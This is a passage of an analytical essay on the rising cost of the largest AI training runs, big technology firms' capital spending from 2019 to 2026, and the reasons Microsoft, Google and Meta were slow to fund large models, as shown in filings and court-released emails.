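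### What the runs cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 models published up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. They started with the price of the chips, then added the cost of the rest of the server and about 23% for the network connecting the servers. To calculate how much value the hardware lost during a run, they assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips come out.

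GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but the study puts the cost of the training run at only $40 million because the run used up a small part of the hardware's value. For illustration, if the chips were two years old when training began, they were worth about $420 million. A 95-day run would use up about 8% of that, or $35 million, and electricity would bring the total close to the study's figure.

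The $30 million for Gemini Ultra is less certain, because Google does not sell TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 chip cost about $2,200 to make and would have sold for about $12,100 if Google had priced it like a GPU. They used a figure between the two, about $5,200. This estimate is the main reason Gemini Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4, even though it took more than twice the compute.

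On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Over the whole development of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the cost, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%.

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the cost of hardware for the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million. GPT-4's total was a little over twice the cost of its final training run. If the same ratio held for GPT-3, its final run cost about $2 million, less than half of Li's rental estimate, and GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much to train, for 67 times the compute.

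Across all 41 models, the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Calculating costs from rental prices gives a factor of 2.5. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raises the growth rate to about threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues projected that if the trend continued from GPT-4, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

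Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which comes to $490 million at about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, gives the same total. This is above the trend from GPT-4, which would have reached only about $300 million by July 2025. The estimate relies on xAI's often vague public statements. It may be somewhat low, because completing 5 × 10^26 operations in that many hours would have required each chip to sustain about 57% of its peak speed at the usual precision, which is above the typical range.

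By July 2026 the trend had risen to about $740 million, but the cost of the most expensive known run had not kept up. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the record in the database at each date and finds that it was still only about ten times GPT-4's cost. Some leading developers were spending much less on each model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

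### More money or cheaper computing

Grok 4 took about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute and cost about 107 times as much at rental prices. The remaining factor of 15 came from the lower price of each operation:

1,600 ≈ 107 × 15

Because the two factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where more money accounts for about 63% of the growth and cheaper computing for about 37%. xAI used 79 times as many chip-hours as OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and paid about $2 for each, compared with Li's $1.50. But an H100 did about 20 times as much work per hour as a V100.

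The split depends on what GPT-3 cost. If its final run cost $2 million, the share due to higher spending rises to about 75%. If it cost nearly $12 million, the figure at the highest Amazon rate, higher spending and cheaper computing would have contributed equally. In Epoch AI's broader trends, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and compute fivefold, so compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and spending accounts for 78% of the growth. Higher spending therefore contributed more than cheaper computing on any likely estimate, and probably accounted for between three-fifths and four-fifths of the growth.

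Firms spent the extra money on longer runs as well as on more chips. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a firm planning a run of more than about nine months would get a better model for its money by starting later. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, firms will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

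Cheaper computing accounted for the smaller share, but it greatly reduced the price of the model Jones had in mind. A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have cost $460 million in 2020 at Li's rental price, and about $31 million in 2025 at Grok 4's price per operation. When a company eventually spent the half-billion dollars Jones had proposed for a single run, it got 16 times as much compute as he had expected.

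## What company accounts show

xAI was the first company known to have spent about half a billion dollars on one training run. Jones wrote about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and put each one's spending at about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. All three publish accounts, so anyone can check those figures, see what the money paid for and compare it with what they spend now.

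### Jones's $20 billion figures

The table draws on the annual results of Alphabet (2021), Amazon and Facebook (2021), and on Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator. Facebook renamed itself Meta later in 2021. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs, which include research. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. All amounts are in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

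| Firm | Capex, 2019 | Capex, 2020 | Research and development, 2020 | Operating cash flow, 2020 | Free cash flow, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 23.5 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 65.1 | 42.8 |
| Amazon | 16.9 | 40.1 | 42.7 | 66.1 | 31.0 |
| Microsoft | 13.9 | 15.4 | 19.3 | 60.7 | 45.2 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 15.7 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 38.7 | 23.0 |
| All four | 70.0 | 93.6 | 108.0 | 230.6 | 142.1 |

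Amazon's free cash flow is higher than the other figures in its row would give because Amazon first subtracts $5.1 billion of incentives and sale proceeds from its capex, leaving net capex of $35.0 billion.

When Jones published his post on 27 July 2020, Microsoft had released its annual results five days earlier, and the latest full-year figures for Alphabet and Amazon were for 2019. Those figures put the three firms' combined capex at $55.9 billion, close to Jones's $60 billion, and their research spending at $81.2 billion, about a third more than he assumed. A $1 billion project would have equalled 2.0% of Alphabet's combined capex and research spending in 2020, 1.2% of Amazon's and 2.9% of Microsoft's, compared with 2.5% using Jones's round numbers.

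The three firms also had $119 billion of free cash flow in 2020, after paying for all their research and capital expenditure. Jones's total for the budgets themselves was almost the same, by coincidence. Alphabet spent $31.1 billion on share buybacks. Microsoft spent $23.0 billion on buybacks and $15.1 billion on dividends. Alphabet and Microsoft each still held about $137 billion in cash and securities. A $500 million training run would have cost 1.6% of what Alphabet spent on buybacks, so Google could have paid for one without cancelling anything.

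Alphabet was used to large losses on speculative projects. Its "Other Bets", the group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost $4.5 billion in 2020, about 970 times the estimated $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3. The firms clearly had the money, but Jones's budget figures are a less reliable guide to how much of it they could have moved into AI.

### What the budgets paid for

Most research spending goes to staff. Microsoft (2020) lists wages, benefits, employee shares, outside programmers and translation among its research costs, and attributes the 14% rise in 2020 to cloud engineering, LinkedIn, devices and gaming. Microsoft had cited AI engineering as one reason for the previous year's rise, but did not cite it for 2020. Facebook paid $4.9 billion of its $18.4 billion in research costs in its own shares. A firm cannot redirect such spending to chips without dismissing staff, so little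 of the research half of Jones's $40 billion was available for a training run.

Amazon's $42.7 billion covers more than research. Amazon calls the item "technology and content" and, according to the notes to its accounts, also includes in it the staff who maintain its online stores and the rent, electricity and depreciation of data centres. Depreciation is the part of an asset's price that a firm charges to each year of its use, so adding this item to capex counts some servers twice, once when Amazon buys them and again as they lose value.

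Much of Amazon's capex had little to do with computing. It more than doubled in 2020, from $16.9 billion to $40.1 billion, while the company expanded the floor space of its warehouses and delivery centres by 50% to keep up with pandemic shopping. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the large technology firms' spending, Fitzgerald (2026) estimates that about 44% of Amazon's capex over ten years went to its cloud business, AWS. At that share, AWS would have received roughly $18 billion in 2020.

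Capex can also understate spending on computing, because it leaves out some leased equipment. Under a finance lease, a firm pays in instalments to use an asset for most of its life, which is close to buying it on credit. Amazon acquired $13.7 billion of property and equipment this way in 2019 and $11.6 billion in 2020, none of which appears in the table. Including it raises Amazon's total to $30.6 billion in 2019 and $51.7 billion in 2020, so the increase between the two years is 69% instead of 138%. Facebook's capex figure already includes its repayments on finance leases, which were only $0.6 billion in 2020.

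Even data-centre spending was mainly for purposes other than AI. Microsoft expected its capital expenditure to rise "to support growth in our cloud offerings", which at the time mostly meant storage, databases and office software for business customers. Facebook planned to spend $21 billion to $23 billion in 2021 on data centres, servers, networks and offices. None of the four firms gave a separate figure for AI. A firm that wanted to train a much larger model would have had to buy new equipment, because most of its existing servers lacked suitable chips and were already serving customers. Each firm had ample free cash to do this.

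### Growth before and after GPT-4

The firms define capex differently when they talk to investors, and some leave out finance leases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* avoids this problem by taking cash spending and new finance leases directly from the filings. It covers the four firms above and the software company Oracle, all of them "hyperscalers", meaning firms that run cloud or internet services from very large data centres. Epoch AI found that their combined capex grew about 70% a year after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025.

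The next table combines these figures with the firms' accounts and Fitzgerald's tally. Not all rows cover the same firms or count leases the same way, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Capex, billions of dollars | Firms covered and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | Four firms, from their accounts |
| 2020 | 94 | Four firms, from their accounts |
| 2021 | 99 | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta only, from their accounts |
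| 2023 | 150–170 | Five firms, worked back from 2025 at Epoch AI's growth rate |
| 2024 | about 250 | Four firms, from Fitzgerald's tally |
| 2025 | nearly 500 | Five firms, from Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 720–740 | Four firms, from the companies' guidance |

Amazon accounted for about 90% of the three firms' increase in capex between 2019 and 2021, so the growth in the first three rows is weak evidence that the firms as a group had taken Jones's advice. Amazon (2022) reported operating cash flow of $46.3 billion for 2021 and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, which means that it spent $55.4 billion on property and equipment, net of incentives and asset sales. That was $42.7 billion more than in 2019. Over the same two years, Alphabet's capex rose by only about $1 billion, to $24.6 billion, and Meta's by less than $4 billion, to $19.2 billion.

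Much of the money went into warehouses. In Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2022, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the growth of its shopping business had forced it to double, in 24 months, a warehouse network that had taken 25 years to build. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was also growing by 34% a year, so some of the money went into servers, mostly to meet ordinary demand. If AI had been the main reason for the increase, Alphabet and Meta should have raised their spending sharply too, since they had large AI laboratories and no comparable warehouse network.

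Amazon's capex surged twice, first while it was building warehouses and then while it was building for AI. After incentives and sales, capex more than quadrupled from 2019 to 2021, then grew only 40% over the next three years, to $77.7 billion in 2024. In 2025 it jumped by $50.7 billion, to about $128 billion, and Amazon attributed the increase primarily to AI. The company expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 figure.

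In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and more than twice what they spent in all of 2020. Fitzgerald lists Amazon at $78.7 billion, Alphabet at $51.4 billion, Microsoft at $45.2 billion and Meta at $34.9 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same figures for Alphabet and Microsoft from the companies' own results.

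The firms' guidance for the full year is $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. In January, their guidance totalled about $640 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, not because it wanted less. Alphabet and Amazon have told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms' total is likely to reach $1 trillion.

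The 2026 guidance for the three firms Jones named totals about $590 billion, almost ten times the $60 billion he assumed and 7.6 times what they spent in 2020.

AI now accounts for most of the growth in capex, but not all capex is spent on AI. AWS received $51.1 billion of Amazon's capex in the third quarter, or about 65% by Fitzgerald's own figures, although the tally gives 73%. The rest went to Amazon's other businesses. Alphabet spent the vast majority of its capex on technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that infrastructure spending was for servers and networking equipment, and 35% was for data centres, which can last up to 40 years.

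### How much of the computing reaches the leading AI developers

A hyperscaler may rent its AI chips to outside customers or use them to choose advertisements, so high capital spending does not necessarily mean large training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

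The estimate converts every AI chip into the number of H100s that would match its peak speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Installing chips takes time, so Epoch AI assumes that between 12 million and 16 million were in operation.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents. This rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 supports this estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, it would rent about 900,000 H100s for a year, which is a plausible average for a fleet growing from 400,000 to 1.7 million.

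Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies together had under 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the computing power in operation. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips, but their laboratories get only some of them. Google has said about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought Meta was using about half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that the two laboratories used roughly 15% of the world total.

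These figures add up to between 35% and 45%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another five percentage points. Epoch AI calls the estimates more tentative than its usual work, and the numbers for Google and Meta are little more than informed guesses. Still, the total would be well above half only if the three independent companies were using far more than Epoch AI thinks.

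Developers use most of this computing to serve users and run experiments, so large final training runs of the kind Jones had in mind take up a small part of it. Developers' computing is probably less than half of the world's AI computing.

The developers' total computing bills, however, have become very large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That is more than Amazon's entire capex in 2020, which included warehouses, and not far below the $60 billion that Jones assumed for three technology giants together. Anthropic's bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, or roughly $6.5 billion. Its quarterly bill then doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second. If it stayed at that level for the rest of the year, the two companies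 would spend about $71 billion on computing in 2026.

OpenAI's $50 billion equals about 7% of the four firms' planned capex, but the two sums are not directly comparable. OpenAI's bill is mostly rent, while capex buys machines that the owner can rent out for years. OpenAI also rents from companies outside the four, including Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

The developers' share of the world's AI computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the total, and their computing power quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could no longer keep quadrupling their computing power by outbidding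 other users. The industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### Whether the cost of a run is still trivial

In 2020, Alphabet's capital expenditure matched the $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3 about every two hours. In the third quarter of 2026, it matched the $490 million cost of training Grok 4 about every 21 hours. By this measure, the largest known training run is still trivial for a company of Alphabet's size, although much less so than in 2020.

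The table makes the same comparison for groups of firms. Grok 4 dates from 2025 but is still the largest known training run. The free cash flow in the last column is Fitzgerald's total for the twelve months to September 2026.

| | GPT-3 and 2020 budgets | Grok 4 and 2026 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the final run | $4.6 million | $490 million |
| Capex of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | $78 billion | $590 billion |
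| The run as a share of that capex | 0.006% | 0.08% |
| Free cash flow of the three firms and Meta | $142 billion | $62 billion |
| The run as a share of that cash flow | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| A run costing 100 times as much, as a share of that cash flow | 0.3% | 79% |

The cost of the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The three firms' capital spending grew about 1.4-fold a year between 2020 and 2026, so the largest run's share of that spending rose about fourteenfold. Even an undisclosed run costing $5 billion would be less than 1% of the three firms' capital spending for 2026.

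The share of free cash flow has risen far more, about 240-fold, because the firms now spend nearly all the cash they bring in. In 2020, the four firms spent about 40% of their operating cash flow on capex. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter. Over twelve months, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

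Reported profits can hide this change because a firm deducts the price of a server from its profits over several years. Around 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all lengthened that period from three years to four, and Alphabet now generally uses six. Free cash flow falls by the full price when the firm pays for the server.

The firms have negative free cash flow because they have chosen to build data centres, not because they are running out of money. They could make it positive again by building fewer. Alphabet's third-quarter figure of minus $9.1 billion also included a European fine and stocks of equipment for TPU systems that it was selling. Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund its plans. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' computing power. Supplies of chips and electricity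 now limit spending too.

Still, the firms have less freedom than they had in 2020. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow was well above forecasts, while some of its rivals were having to raise more money from investors to cover the cost of AI. Investors can also react harshly. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, although much of the fall was due to disappointing revenue and slower growth in search advertising. Alphabet has also signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, so it cannot cut future spending as easily as it could cancel a share buyback.

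A training run also has a higher opportunity cost now. In 2020 a firm could have paid for a $500 million run by buying back slightly fewer shares, but in 2026 it would probably have to take chips away from paying customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", so Microsoft could have rented out every chip it uses for training.

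These changes matter most for the kind of sudden jump that Jones expected. A run costing 100 times as much as Grok 4 would cost $49 billion and occupy about 2.8 million H100s for a year, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. It would take about a quarter of Alphabet's capex for 2026, whereas a run costing 100 times as much as GPT-3 would have taken only about 2% in 2020. A run costing ten times as much as Grok 4 would cost $4.9 billion, or about 2.5% of Alphabet's 2026 capex, so a tenfold increase over the largest known run would take about the same share of Alphabet's budget in 2026 as a hundredfold increase would have in 2020.

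## Why the firms held back, and what changed their minds

In 2020 the firms' budgets were public, but outsiders had to guess why so little of the money went into training larger models. Two American court cases have since made some of the executives' emails public: the government's antitrust case against Google, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015, accuses it of abandoning its charitable purpose. His case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

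The emails are better evidence than later interviews, because the people who wrote them did not know how things would turn out. But lawyers chose which emails to file, and nearly all of those come from Microsoft and OpenAI, so Google's and Meta's reasons are harder to establish.

### Branwen's account of the laboratories

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that each laboratory had its own reason not to build a GPT-3. Google had two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Branwen thought Brain was too practical and short-term to gamble on scale. It did build some very large sparse models, but Branwen thought this was mainly because it expected to use them in products such as Google Translate.

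In Branwen's view, DeepMind was ambitious enough but believed that general intelligence would require the right algorithms. Its researchers expected to invent these one by one, reproducing the parts of a mammal's brain, and saw computing power as a tool for finding them. Once a design worked, as with the game-playing program AlphaZero, they would pay to scale it up. They were in no hurry, because Google covered their costs and they thought competitors could not easily match their staff and code. OpenAI had far less money and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose by betting on making simple networks much larger. Branwen dismissed FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, as irrelevant.

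Branwen worked from papers, interviews and researchers' tweets, without inside knowledge. The account of DeepMind was soon out of date, if it was ever right. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with twice GPT-3's compute, by the end of 2020, so it must have decided to scale up no later than a few months after the GPT-3 paper. Two years later, in a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen wrote that both Google laboratories had moved "enormously towards scaling", DeepMind fairly quickly and Brain perhaps more slowly. Branwen added that this was to be expected, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that OpenAI's rivals would never admit their mistake until it was too late.

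OpenAI had not always believed in scale either. In February 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, because engineers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment. A month later he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against Musk and to show that it had needed investors, so it had a reason to pick emails about how much money the work would take.

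Even in July 2017, Sutskever wrote that several key ideas were missing. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, mainly by having programs compete against each other in simulated worlds. This is close to the view Branwen later attributed to DeepMind. Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI was asking for money to scale up before it had settled on scaling language models.

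### Early estimates of the cost

OpenAI's founders were talking about billions of dollars well before Jones did. In 2015 Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. According to Fortune (2024), Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. As a charity, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

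These sums were for a whole research programme over several years, and the next step was much cheaper. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. The total is about four times Li's later estimate of the cost of GPT-3's training run.

### What Microsoft refused and what it paid for

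Microsoft heard OpenAI's case for more computing long before GPT-3, and at first turned it down. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit, many of them exhibits Musk's side selected. The documents show that Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with cheap computing in 2016, partly to win a prominent customer from Amazon. OpenAI paid $10 million for computing worth $60 million.

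In August 2017 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for much more computing so that OpenAI could train a program to beat the best human teams at the video game Dota 2. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Altman's estimate that this would take about $300 million of computing at list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only a small part. The $300 million is about 65 times Li's estimate for GPT-3.

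Jason Zander, an executive in Microsoft's cloud business, called the cost a "non-starter". Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Nadella could not tell how the research would help Microsoft, though he noticed that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams. The executives worried most that OpenAI might take its business to Amazon and criticise Microsoft on the way out. They still turned OpenAI down, and it rented the computing from Google.

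Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind, and on 12 June 2019 he explained why in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, released as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to win games. Then the laboratories used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy them. Google had published the design of BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, but Microsoft still took about six months to train its own version because its systems were inadequate.

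Meanwhile, Google was putting such models into its products. It had just gained 10 percentage points on one of the measures Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions. Scott found the sentence completion in Gmail "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Money alone would not have closed the gap at once, because Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small and used to modest projects. Scott also warned in his email that they would have to learn how to scale up even after they got more resources. They learned fairly quickly. By early 2020 Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG, which has 50 times as many parameters as BERT-large.

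Scott was trying to win support for a deal, so he had a reason to stress how far behind Microsoft was. Most of the email is still blacked out. Its exhibit number begins with DX, which suggests that Google, the defendant in the antitrust case, submitted it. Google would have benefited from showing that Microsoft's search engine lagged because of Microsoft's own choices. Nadella probably favoured the deal already, since he replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) therefore gives the exchange too much weight by crediting it with starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

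Later that month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. They warned in a memo that building a comparable programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", according to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony in May 2026. Microsoft also wanted a customer whose demands would show it what its data centres needed. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing power than from its share of the profits. Gates, however, thought Microsoft should develop the technology itself.

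The companies announced the investment in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that the two would develop supercomputers together. Within six months they had built the first one, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

| Date | Microsoft's decision | What it had seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Supplied $60 million of computing for $10 million | A well-known research group that was using Amazon's cloud |
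| 2017–18 | Refused about $300 million of computing | Programs that played Dota 2 |
| July 2019 | Invested $1 billion | BERT in Google's products, and GPT-2 |
| March 2021 | Invested up to $2 billion more | GPT-3 |
| January 2023 | Invested $10 billion more | ChatGPT, though talks had begun in 2022 |

### Whether Microsoft is a counterexample

Microsoft's investment weakens Jones's argument in one respect. A year before Jones published his post, Microsoft, one of the three firms it named, had already committed the sum it proposed. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt the technology giants to act, but it had been trained on Microsoft's own computers. Nadella and Scott had not needed GPT-3 to persuade them. They were already alarmed that a model with about one five-hundredth of its parameters was improving a competitor's products.

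Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI had to cover salaries, experiments and several years of computing, and GPT-3's final training run cost about 0.5% of it. Microsoft also got part of the money back as payment for cloud services. As far as outsiders know, it did not support a run with ten times GPT-3's compute until GPT-4. So Microsoft had accepted the case for investing in large models by 2019, but spent little of its money on the single large run that Jones had in mind.

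Microsoft's next commitment also came before ChatGPT. In April 2022, while the company was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the software for its personal computers. GeekWire reported the email in its May 2026 coverage of Nadella's testimony. He also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

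Microsoft had ample free cash, so it almost certainly had the money for a second machine. If Nadella's account is right, chips and people who could build such systems were already a tighter limit than money by 2022. But he was testifying for a defendant, and Microsoft's lawyers wanted the jury to see how much the company had risked and given up.

### Google had the chips

Google had less excuse than Microsoft for holding back, because it already owned the hardware. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs, he wrote, and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. Brain's large jobs apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. These figures are second-hand and come from a competitor, though Sutskever had worked at Google until 2015.

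If we assume for illustration that Google's 2017 GPUs were a third as fast as the V100s OpenAI used, the 5,000 that DeepMind rented for AlphaGo could have trained GPT-3 in about 11 weeks. Brain's whole fleet could have done it in about four days. In practice the fleet served many teams, and most of its chips were probably not connected well enough to train one model together. Still, Google had been willing to give thousands of chips to a single project it believed in.

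Sutskever mentions that Google had also recently used about 100 times the usual amount of computing to optimise the structure of one image classifier, a task that normally takes up researchers' time. Branwen, who had once been very interested in such automated searches, later decided that the computing would have been better used to enlarge a standard model. Google's choice supports the part of Branwen's account that concerns belief, since its researchers had plenty of computing and used it to look for better designs.

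Google's clearest admission came in December 2025, when Sergey Brin, who co-founded the company and still sits on the board of its parent, spoke at Stanford's engineering school. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), he said Google "for sure messed up" after it published the 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built GPT-3. He said Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough or invested enough in scaling the compute, and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

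Google was also scared of its own chatbots. It announced Meena in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and LaMDA in 2021, but did not offer either to the general public as a finished product before ChatGPT. In the 2022 comment, Branwen thought that Google's inability to release products had become a bigger obstacle than its researchers' doubts about scaling, and was driving those researchers to start-ups.

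Brin's regret was limited to models. He pointed out that Google had been designing its own AI chips for about 12 years and had invested in data centres on a scale few others could match. When a student asked what would happen once companies ran out of data and computing, he answered that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade. He called computing the "dessert" that follows the algorithmic work. Although Brin regretted not scaling up sooner, he still held much the same view of research that Branwen had blamed for the delay.

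### The case of Meta

The evidence about Meta comes mostly from Branwen, who found the company puzzling. In the 2022 comment, Branwen noted that Meta was buying large numbers of GPUs and that the most interesting work at FAIR relied on scale. Meta's researchers had also solved part of the engineering problem early. According to Sutskever's email, in 2017 they trained an image model on 256 GPUs almost 256 times as fast as on one.

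Branwen suspected that Meta's leaders were the obstacle. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, scoffed at scaling and proposed systems built from carefully engineered modules. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was steering the company towards the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds. Branwen guessed that researchers who believed in scaling were reluctant to propose it openly. That is speculation, but it would help to explain why Meta took two years to reproduce GPT-3, even though the project was small and cheap. Zuckerberg's investment in the metaverse also shows that he did not need proof of a market before spending heavily on a technology.

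### Which explanation fits best

Disbelief in scaling is a good explanation for the firms' low spending before GPT-3. Scott said he had dismissed the leading laboratories' work, Shum saw no breakthrough coming, and Brin said Google did not take its own invention seriously. Disbelief is a weaker explanation after 2020, because DeepMind had already trained Gopher and Google went on to train PaLM. Many researchers had changed their minds, but budgets had not yet risen to match. Jones came to a similar view. Nine months after the post, he still thought AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but wrote that convincing the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought".

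Fear of embarrassment better explains why Google kept its chatbots from the public than why it did not train larger ones. A firm can train a model without telling the public, as DeepMind did when it trained Gopher and did not announce it for a year. But the fear would still have made a larger budget harder to justify, because an unreleased model brings in no money of its own.

Another common explanation is that Google was protecting its search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts than a page of links does. Neither Brin nor Branwen gives this as a reason, although an executive would be unlikely to volunteer it. Google had quickly put BERT into its search engine, so it was not avoiding language models altogether. The explanation also does not account for Microsoft or Meta, which had much less search advertising to lose.

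The lack of a product held all of them back. Zander refused Altman's request because of the cost, and Nadella could not see what Microsoft would get out of it. Even in 2022, Microsoft wanted signs of a business. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that OpenAI's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion. The target was 1% of that investment, so Microsoft was asking for evidence of customers and was prepared to wait to earn its money back.

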